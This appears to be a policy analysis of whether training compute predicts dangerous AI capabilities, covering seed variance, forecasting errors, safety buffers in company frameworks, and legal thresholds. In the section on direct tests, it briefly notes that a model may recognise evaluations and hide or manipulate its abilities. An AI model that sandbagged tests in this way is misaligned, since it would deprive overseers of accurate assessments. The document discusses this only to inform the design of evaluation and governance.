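Needing a lot of inference compute limits how often people can use a capability more than whether anyone can use it once. A model with 70 billion parameters that normally answers in 1,000 tokens uses 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP per answer. Ten thousand times as much is 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute in a 10^24 FLOP training run. The compute requirement therefore offers little protection against harms that need only one success, such as one working design for a weapon. It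 offers more against harms that require scale, such as running thousands of hacking agents at once.

### Gains after testing

A developer or regulator counts a model's training compute once and tests the model at a particular time, but its scores can rise afterwards. The simplest way to raise them is to let the model write more. An evaluator who tested the original Qwen model on AIME with a 4,000-token limit would have recorded 1%, but a user could later have reached 78% by changing one setting.

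Outsiders can also add tools, prompts and fine-tuning. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, so far more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one. A company can restrict fine-tuning and test each update before release while it keeps the model on its own servers, but not after it publishes the parameters.

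Better testing would reveal some of these gains in advance. Zavidnyi and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at several output limits, and an evaluator can fine-tune a model on the dangerous task before concluding that it lacks the ability. Neither step would reveal gains from methods that don't exist yet. Before OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, an outside evaluator would probably have missed the roughly tenfold gain that reasoning training brought on some benchmarks, even after trying every known prompt and tool on GPT-4o.

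Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a safety buffer, meaning that developers apply protective measures while a model is still somewhat below the level they consider dangerous. To set the size of the buffer, developers have to estimate how much capability others will be able to add while the model is in use. A published model may stay in use for years, and Epoch AI's estimates of the gain from reasoning training alone range from 1x to 100x.

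## What still varies when one developer keeps its recipe

A developer that trains a larger model with its own data, architecture and post-training faces less uncertainty than an outsider comparing models across the industry. It knows its own compute figures, and most of the factors described so far are the same in its small and large models. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance and from error in the developer's own forecast. The 41x gap between models from the same developer doesn't measure this uncertainty, because a company's released models come from several generations of data and methods. A developer that plans its safety tests by extrapolating from smaller models relies on this uncertainty being small.

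### Repeating a run with a new seed

Training starts from random parameter values and usually presents the text in random order. A number called the random seed determines both, so repeating a run with a new seed shows how much chance changes the result. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing only the starting values.

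| Benchmark | Average score | Standard deviation across the ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.1% | 0.12 points |
| ARC Challenge | 39.7% | 0.87 points |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 0.52 points |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | 11.9% | 1.75 points |

On HellaSwag, the 0.12-point deviation due to luck is equivalent to less than 2% more compute. This estimate is based on the Gopher models in the earlier comparison, whose scores rose from 57% to 70% at a rate of about 18 points per tenfold increase in compute. HumanEval is noisier, partly because it has only 164 problems, so its deviation of 1.75 points is about three problems. If HumanEval scores rose with compute only as fast as MMLU-Pro scores do, that deviation would be equivalent to a factor of about 1.6 in compute.

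Changing the order of the training text as well seems to make little difference in most runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent within each size, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where the loss spiked and the final scores were unusually low. Two bad runs in ten is a lot, but a developer watching the loss would notice such a spike and could restart from an earlier saved version.

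Models with similar average scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues' models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual questions, about halfway between chance and full agreement. Luck therefore affected which questions a model got right more than how many it got right.

All of these models are small by current standards. Each 7-billion-parameter run used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the European threshold. Repeating a frontier run ten times to measure how much results vary by chance would be extremely expensive.

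### Abilities that appear in only some runs

Chance matters more for a single skill that a model either learns or doesn't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into one group that mostly succeeded and another that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size could still see a sudden jump if one model happened to fail and the next larger one succeeded.

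Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in real language models. They took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then retrained each model 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some versions of the smaller model scored near 0% because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, which is chance. All versions of the larger model scored around chance or better.

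The smaller model's loss on the MMLU answers also split into groups, so the grouping wasn't just a result of marking answers right or wrong. But its loss on the training text varied smoothly across seeds. A developer could therefore predict the training loss well and still not know whether the model would acquire a particular skill. Retraining a damaged model on a small dataset is an artificial test, though, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

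*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on the same ten-seed models as *PolyPythias*. In one task, the model is given the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and has to continue with 9. It can do this with two kinds of attention head, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. One kind selects the previous token, and the other finds the matching place earlier in the sequence and copies what came next. The probability of the right answer stayed low for much of training, then jumped when the model learned these attention patterns.

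Baherwani and colleagues tested whether the patterns caused the jump by copying the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads from just after the jump into the version of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the improvement. Such patterns are hard to learn because the model has to pick out a few useful tokens from many, and its starting values affect when, or whether, it learns to do so.

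Some of the smaller models never learned the repetition task, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Models of every size were trained on the same amount of text, so the 160-million-parameter models used about 11 times as much compute as the smallest ones. Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in four at either size.

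The order in which models learn skills is more predictable than the timing. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks as models from four families trained. The order in which models learned the tasks had an average rank correlation of 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, and tasks that combined several skills mostly appeared after their components. A developer that knows the component skills of a dangerous ability could therefore watch for them.

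Benchmarks that draw on many skills probably average out much of this luck, which would explain why HellaSwag scores barely changed between seeds. When a model is trained with close to the minimum compute needed to learn a particular skill, one failed run is only weak evidence that models can't learn it with that much compute.

### Forecasting loss, then scores

Developers usually forecast a benchmark score in two steps:

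1. They train small models with several compute budgets and fit a curve such as L = a × C^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute, b is negative and c is the unavoidable loss. Extending the curve gives the expected loss of the large model.
2. They fit a second curve, often S-shaped, that relates loss to benchmark score. They then read off the score at the expected loss.

OpenAI used the first step for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code soon after training began, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Meta used both steps for its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted the probability of the correct answers on ARC Challenge, then converted it into accuracy. This forecast also extended over a factor of about 10,000 in compute.

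OpenAI described its forecasting accuracy as high, and Meta said its forecast was only slightly too low, but neither description can be converted into orders of magnitude. Meta's result also covers only one benchmark of school science questions. Strong models score near the top of that benchmark, so a forecast of the score can be close even if the forecast of the model's effective compute is badly wrong.

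The error in Gadre and colleagues' forecast of loss, by contrast, can be converted into a difference in compute. By the corrected loss formula from the section on overtraining, the 0.7% error is equivalent to about a 1.2-fold change in their model's compute. At GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same percentage error would be equivalent to about a 2.5-fold change, because more compute can reduce the loss only a little further at that scale.

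In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted such a curve to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model well. That model was about 8 times as large as the largest model in the fit and used about 60 times as much compute. When they extended several independent fits further, the predictions diverged because each fit gave a different estimate of the constant c.

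The result depended heavily on tuning. With 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible, and the law was accurate only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to their settings, so a developer with larger test models should need less tuning.

A more recent forecast of benchmark scores covers a much shorter range. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used early versions of OLMo-3-7B to predict its ARC Challenge accuracy after about 18 times as much training. Two curves based on loss had typical errors of 7 and 13 percentage points. Replacing loss with a measure that tracked the benchmark more closely reduced the error to 2 points.

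The table below converts these errors into compute. It assumes that the score is near 50% and that the score corrected for guessing rises with compute at the rate Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro.

| Forecast | Compute gap | Error | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on code | up to 10,000x | "high accuracy" | not convertible |
| Largest Llama 3, ARC Challenge | about 10,000x | slightly too low | not convertible |
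| Gadre and colleagues, loss | 300x | 0.7% | about 0.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B, ARC Challenge, better measure | 18x | 2 points | about 0.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B, ARC Challenge, S-shaped curve from loss | 18x | 7 points | about 0.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B, ARC Challenge, exponential curve from loss | 18x | 13 points | about 0.9 |

The last three conversions are rough because the slope comes from a different benchmark and from comparisons between separate models. Within a single run, extra compute adds training text but no parameters, so scores may rise more slowly and the true errors in compute may be larger.

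The 41x gap corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. When one developer keeps its recipe fixed, a good forecast can be much less uncertain than that, but a poor forecast of a single benchmark can be just as uncertain. Published forecasts may also be more accurate than typical ones, since companies have little reason to publicise their failures.

### Why benchmark scores are harder to predict

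Benchmark performance is hard to predict from compute partly because of how multiple-choice tests are scored. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For about 90% of ARC Challenge questions, the probability a model gave to the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with its training compute. That share fell to about 40% when they measured the probability relative to the other options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

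Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to predict because a developer has to predict the probabilities a model will give the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over other possible text, and a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but gets the question wrong.

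The question format can also delay gains in a benchmark score and then make them appear suddenly. Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model whose score on the standard version of MMLU jumped after about 800 billion tokens. Their 7-billion-parameter models improved steadily in the cloze format, which doesn't require choosing a letter, while their scores on the standard version were still near chance. A developer following only the standard version would have had little warning of a jump.

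Many tasks don't follow the expected curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough with falling loss to fit a simple law. On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, were noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

That share can depend on the models and the test setup as well as the tasks. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but followed a clean curve in Magnusson and colleagues'. The two groups set up the test differently, including the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson and colleagues' data because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore become predictable with larger models or a better test.

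When a task shows no trend, its forecast error can't be expressed in orders of magnitude of compute, because the slope of score against compute is close to zero. When a score jumps suddenly, an error in compute can only describe how far off the prediction of the jump's timing was. In their best cases, Snell and colleagues could predict the jump up to fourfold ahead in compute, or 0.6 orders of magnitude.

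### When the recipe changes between generations

The narrow spread applies only while the relationships behind the forecast stay the same. Some changes to the recipe are fairly unlikely to disturb them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues used the same text to train two versions of a transformer that rescale their internal numbers at different points. At equal loss, they scored about the same on several easy benchmarks, so a developer could compare them by loss alone.

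Changing the training text is riskier for forecasts because two models with the same loss may then have different abilities. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which training corpus seemed better for a task. But Meta's forecast for ARC Challenge was fairly accurate even though it fitted its second curve partly on Llama 2 models, which had different training data.

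Reasoning training is a larger change. It happens after pre-training, so a forecast based on the base model's loss can't account for the gain. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of that gain, a developer who extended the curve for its older models would have underestimated its first reasoning model by about one order of magnitude, and possibly two, which is more than any error in the table above.

A developer can fit a new curve by training several small models with the new method. But it can't check how well that curve extends to large models until it has trained one, so its forecast is least reliable for the first large model built with the method.

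## Whether warning margins are wider than the spread

A developer that can't forecast exactly when its models will gain a dangerous capability can leave room for error by acting early. Its warning margin is the gap in compute between a tested model and the point at which it expects the capability to appear. For example, if a developer expects models to be able to help an amateur build a biological weapon at 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a margin of 4x. That margin is wide enough only if very few models gain the ability with a quarter of the expected compute.

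Companies have usually stated these margins in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods. A company that doubles its training compute and makes its training methods twice as efficient raises its effective compute fourfold.

### Margins and test intervals in company policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to testing for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger slightly below the level of real concern and aimed for a 6x gap between the two, which it called a safety buffer. Anthropic would pause training if a test triggered before it had stronger security in place.

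The buffer had to be larger than the test interval because a model can fall just short of the trigger on one test. By the next test, its effective compute has grown 4x, and only 6/4 = 1.5x of the buffer remains. Anthropic wanted this remainder so that training could continue safely during the evaluations. But in a 90-day run on a fixed number of chips, a model that reaches that next test a quarter of the way through would use up the remaining 1.5x in another 11 days.

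Google DeepMind set a longer interval in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), aiming to test after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate safety buffer but did not give its size. OpenAI set the shortest interval in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), with tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough.

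Anthropic dropped the 6x figure in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that evaluation science was not mature enough to predict how large a buffer should be. Anthropic kept the 4x interval but extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements triggered a full assessment. The company then had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level, even after widely available improvements. If a model was just below that level, the officer responsible for the policy could allow less than another 4x of training. The 4x figure is therefore only a test interval and doesn't specify how far below the dangerous level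 a model has to be when it passes.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, has no compute trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, but does not quantify that phrase.

| Policy | Increase in effective compute between tests | Time limit | Size of buffer |
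|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x | none stated | none stated |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | 3 months | none stated |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4x | 6 months | none stated |
| Anthropic, 2026 | none stated | 3–6 months, for reports | none stated |

The other two companies also moved away from fixed multiples. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions use alert thresholds, test results that indicate a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. OpenAI's 2025 version ties testing to new deployments that could plausibly reach a dangerous capability. OpenAI was rewriting its framework again in August 2026 after its GPT-6 Astra model neared the critical threshold for hacking, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

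A calendar interval covers more growth in effective compute when progress speeds up. In version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a year, so effective compute grows 9x. At that rate, effective compute grows 1.7–3x in three to six months. At double the rate of progress, which Anthropic equates with growth of 81x a year, it grows 3–9x in the same period. The extra analysis for significantly more capable models should catch some of that growth, depending on which models Anthropic puts in that category.

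### Margins in law

The European AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers a legal presumption that brings a model under the stricter rules, and testing follows. The threshold is not a warning margin in the sense used here, because the Act doesn't give the compute at which any particular danger should appear.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to keep a safety margin that allows for capability gains after an assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk, but the code doesn't give its size in compute or any other unit.

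California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their compute thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, so a model could need ten times as much compute to fall under these laws as under the European presumption. That difference is wider than any interval or buffer in the company policies.

### The chance that a model has already crossed

Whether a margin is wide enough depends on how much models vary around the expected crossing point. Suppose the logarithms of their compute efficiency follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude. A model with a margin of m has already crossed if it is at least m times as efficient as expected. The chance of this is

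P = Φ(−log10(m) / s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from the mean.

The 41x gap between models from the same developer gives a standard deviation of s = 0.63 in log10 units. A 4x margin is log10(4) = 0.602, or 0.96 standard deviations. About 17% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so a model 4x below the expected crossing point has about a one in six chance of already having the capability.

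Solving for m gives the margin needed for a chosen level of risk. A 5% chance corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations, so the margin has to be 10^(1.645 × 0.63), or about 11x. For a 1% chance, it has to be about 29x. No company in the table stated a margin that wide.

The result depends heavily on s. When a developer keeps its recipe, a good forecast can be off by only about 0.2 orders of magnitude, so a 4x margin is comfortable.

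| Source of the spread | s | Chance of having crossed at 4x | Margin for 5% | Margin for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good forecast within one recipe | 0.2 | 0.1% | 2.1x | 2.9x |
| Models from one developer, MMLU-Pro | 0.63 | 17% | 11x | 29x |
| Models from all major developers, MMLU-Pro | 0.78 | 22% | 19x | 65x |
| Models from one developer, MATH Level 5 | 0.89 | 25% | 29x | about 120x |
| All major developers, half of the models with reasoning training | 0.93 | 26% | 34x | about 150x |

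Anthropic's 6x buffer does better than 4x when a model is only just at the trigger. The chance that the model has already crossed is 11% with s = 0.63 and below 0.01% with s = 0.2. But a model that narrowly passed the previous test has a buffer of only 1.5x left by the next one, when the chance that it has crossed is 39% with s = 0.63 and 19% with s = 0.2.

Most models would fall between these extremes. If a model is equally likely, on a log scale, to be anywhere from 1.5x to 6x below the danger level when a test first flags it, the average chance that it has already crossed that level is about 23% with s = 0.63 and 3.5% with s = 0.2.

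Testing more often helps a developer with good forecasts. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that, at higher levels of risk, it might test after every doubling of effective compute. A model that narrowly passed would then have 3x of the 6x buffer left at the next test. With s = 0.2, this cuts the worst-case chance from 19% to about 1%. With s = 0.63, the chance falls only from 39% to 22%, because the buffer is too small for that much variation.

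### The first model to cross

A developer mainly needs to know about its own next model, whereas a regulator has to worry about every developer's models. If one careless release of a model with a dangerous capability is enough to cause harm, the first model to gain that capability matters more than the average one.

Suppose ten developers each train a model 4x below the expected crossing point, and each model has a 17% chance of having crossed. If the models vary independently, the chance that at least one has crossed is 1 − 0.83^10, or about 84%.

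To leave only a 5% chance that any of the ten models crosses, the regulator would need a much wider margin, about 41x, because each model's own chance would have to be about 0.5%. The match with the 41x gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is a coincidence. The most efficient of ten such models would typically gain the capability with about a ninth of the expected compute.

If s were 0.2 instead of 0.63, the chance that at least one of the ten models had crossed would be only about 1%. But a regulator that knows only the models' training compute can't use 0.2. That value applies to a developer forecasting from its own small models with a fixed recipe, and the ten developers in this example use different recipes.

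### Which assumptions are doubtful

The least realistic assumption is that the ten models vary independently. Developers train on similar web text, copy published methods and sometimes train on the outputs of the same models. If one developer finds that a certain kind of data makes models unusually good at biology, others may soon use it too. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' efficiencies, the chance that at least one has crossed the threshold falls from 84% to about 56%. With perfect correlation it falls to 17%, because either all ten models would have crossed or none would.

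The calculation also assumes that the expected crossing point is right on average. Developers have to estimate that point before any model has reached it, and an error in the estimate affects every model. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the total standard deviation becomes √(0.63² + 0.5²) = 0.80, and the chance that a single model at the 4x point has crossed rises from 17% to 23%.

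Using a benchmark spread to estimate the spread in a dangerous capability is just as doubtful. Building a weapon or breaking into a network requires a particular combination of skills. Developers' models could differ more in these skills than on a broad test like MMLU-Pro, as they do in competition mathematics. They could also differ less if the task needs many abilities and lacking any one of them makes a model fail, because a model's strengths would then not make up for its weaknesses.

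The 41x figure could be too high or too low. Modest errors in the compute figures could have inflated it from a true spread of 19–34x, which would put the chance at the 4x point between 11% and 16%. Converting the same scatter with the shallower slope for large models gives a spread of about 530x and a chance of 29%, although large models may scatter less. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prepared base models equally for MMLU, the models differed by at most about 4x, which would cut the chance to about 0.5%.

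The assumption of a normal distribution is least reliable in the tails, so it matters most for the wider margins. If a few models are far more efficient than a normal distribution predicts, a 29x margin is too narrow to keep the risk at 1%. There is also little reason to expect a capability to appear at one exact amount of compute. A model's success rate on a dangerous task may rise gradually, and evaluators have to decide what rate counts as crossing the threshold.

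### What effective compute absorbs

The 0.63 figure measures variation at equal training compute, but the company policies use effective compute, which already includes some of that variation. In 2023, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques, and planned to track it with measures such as loss. In 2025, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the gain on relevant tasks that would come from multiplying a baseline model's training compute by K.

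Better training text or a more efficient architecture raises a model's effective compute even when its FLOP count stays the same. Suppose a company trains its next model with 2x the compute and improves its data enough to cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3. Effective compute then rises 6x, so a rule that requires a test after a 4x increase in effective compute would require one here, while a rule with the same threshold for FLOP alone would not.

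A company compares each model with its own earlier ones, so average differences between developers also disappear. For a company that measures effective compute well, the error in its measurements and forecasts is a fairer basis for the calculation than 0.63. That error can still be large, since the published forecasts that can be converted into compute had errors between about 0.1 and 0.9 orders of magnitude.

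Measuring effective compute requires converting scores into compute, and the result depends on the slope used. At the full-sample slope for MMLU-Pro, a 4x increase in effective compute raises a score corrected for guessing from 50% to about 62%. At the slope for larger models, it raises the score only to about 57%. If the shallower slope is correct, a company using the steeper one to detect a 4x increase would wait for a 12-point gain, and effective compute would by then have grown about tenfold.

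Post-training gains are harder to include. Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of pre-trained models and counted other improvements in months, because it had no metric for them. A rule based on FLOP or the base model's loss could have missed GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5 entirely, because most of the improvement came from reasoning training. Testing the finished model on a broad set of benchmarks would have shown a large increase.

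OpenAI has since proposed that the whole industry use a measure close to loss. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Developers would set shared benchmarks using perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations.

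Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss per token, so it falls with better data and architecture as well as with more compute. It would also show that a heavily overtrained small model is weaker than its FLOP count suggests. But it changes very little with compute at the frontier. By the corrected loss formula used earlier, a compute-optimal model trained with 10^25 FLOP has a loss of about 1.91. Four times the compute would lower the loss by 0.02 and the perplexity by 2%. A 1% error in the measured perplexity would be equivalent to nearly a twofold change in compute.

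Developers would also have to agree on which text to use and, because their models divide text into different tokens, on a common unit. A model that had trained on the chosen text would look more capable than it is. Reasoning training can improve a model at mathematics or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so the other evaluations in OpenAI's proposal would have to detect those gains.

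### What direct tests add

An evaluator can avoid most of these conversions by testing for the dangerous capability itself and using compute only to decide when to test. If a model is unexpectedly efficient, its test results should reflect that, whatever the reason.

Suppose a test detects the capability in 90% of the models that have it and never gives a false alarm. A model at the 4x point starts with a 17% chance of having crossed. If it passes the test, that chance falls to

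(0.17 × 0.1) / (0.17 × 0.1 + 0.83) = 2%.

If the test detects only 70% of capable models, the chance after a pass is about 6%. So an imperfect test can lower the chance as much as a large increase in the margin would. At s = 0.63, reducing the chance to 2% without a test would take a margin of about 20x.

A regulator still faces considerable risk when several models pass their tests. With ten independent models at the 4x point and the 90% test, there is about a 16% chance that at least one has crossed the threshold and still passed. The regulator is even worse off if the tests share a weakness, such as a missing tool, because they would all miss the same ability.

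The detection rate depends on how hard evaluators try to bring out a model's abilities. Anthropic originally treated a model as dangerous if post-training could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost, which would have caught many cheap improvements. In October 2024 the company replaced the 1% threshold with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers, because specific methods could go out of date.

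Tests also take time. Anthropic allowed about a month for testing and the resulting decision, and during that month a training run can continue and further post-training can begin. Testing in the middle of a run is especially difficult because the model hasn't yet had the fine-tuning that would reveal what it can do. A model may also recognise a test and hide its abilities, and Anthropic warns that future models could become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

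A margin also has to cover gains after release, which even a perfect test can't measure beforehand. If better tools and fine-tuning raise a model's effective compute by 3x while it is in use, a 4x margin shrinks to about 1.3x.

A wide margin also has a drawback, because the developer has to stop or add protections earlier than it would if it knew the true crossing point. A News reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 as a reason for common standards. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic no longer commits to following its recommended protections at every level regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace.

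### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for fixed thresholds to work. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open model that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the usual formula for estimating training compute, Llama 3 8B used about a fifth as much. Hooker suggests thresholds that move as models change, and a risk index that combines compute with other measures.

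The rate of progress supports her objection to fixed thresholds. Suppose a regulator expects a dangerous capability at 10^26 FLOP and sets its threshold at 10^25, a margin of 10x. Given the spread among major developers' models (s = 0.78), a model just below the threshold has about a 10% chance of already having the capability. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, the expected requirement drops to the threshold in about two years, or in about 15 months at 6x a year. After that, a typical model just below the threshold would have the capability.

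In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend a narrower use of compute, as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. A developer can estimate compute before training, and an outsider can check it more easily than most other measures. Because compute is expensive, the filter also spares most small developers. Heim and Koessler don't think compute should determine which safeguards a model needs, since that decision requires evidence about what the model can do.

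A wide spread is less of a problem when a compute threshold is used to choose which models to examine than when it is used to measure danger. If the threshold selects a harmless model, the only harm is an unnecessary examination. But it can still miss dangerous models, and a threshold low enough to catch them would also select many harmless ones. If a regulator expected a capability at 10^25 FLOP and wanted at most a 5% chance that a model just below the threshold already had it, the threshold would have to be 19 times lower, at about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B would both be above it.

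*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, takes a position between these two. It accepts compute as a useful threshold but recommends combining it with other information, such as risk evaluation results and how widely people use a model. Most of that information becomes available only after training, so compute remains the earliest signal.

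Whether other measures help with the spread depends on how a law combines them with compute. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that exceed 10^26 FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Requiring both spares smaller companies, but it can't catch an unusually efficient model below the compute threshold. The EU's AI Act treats other measures, such as capabilities or number of users, as an alternative to compute, so the Commission could still designate such a model individually after training.
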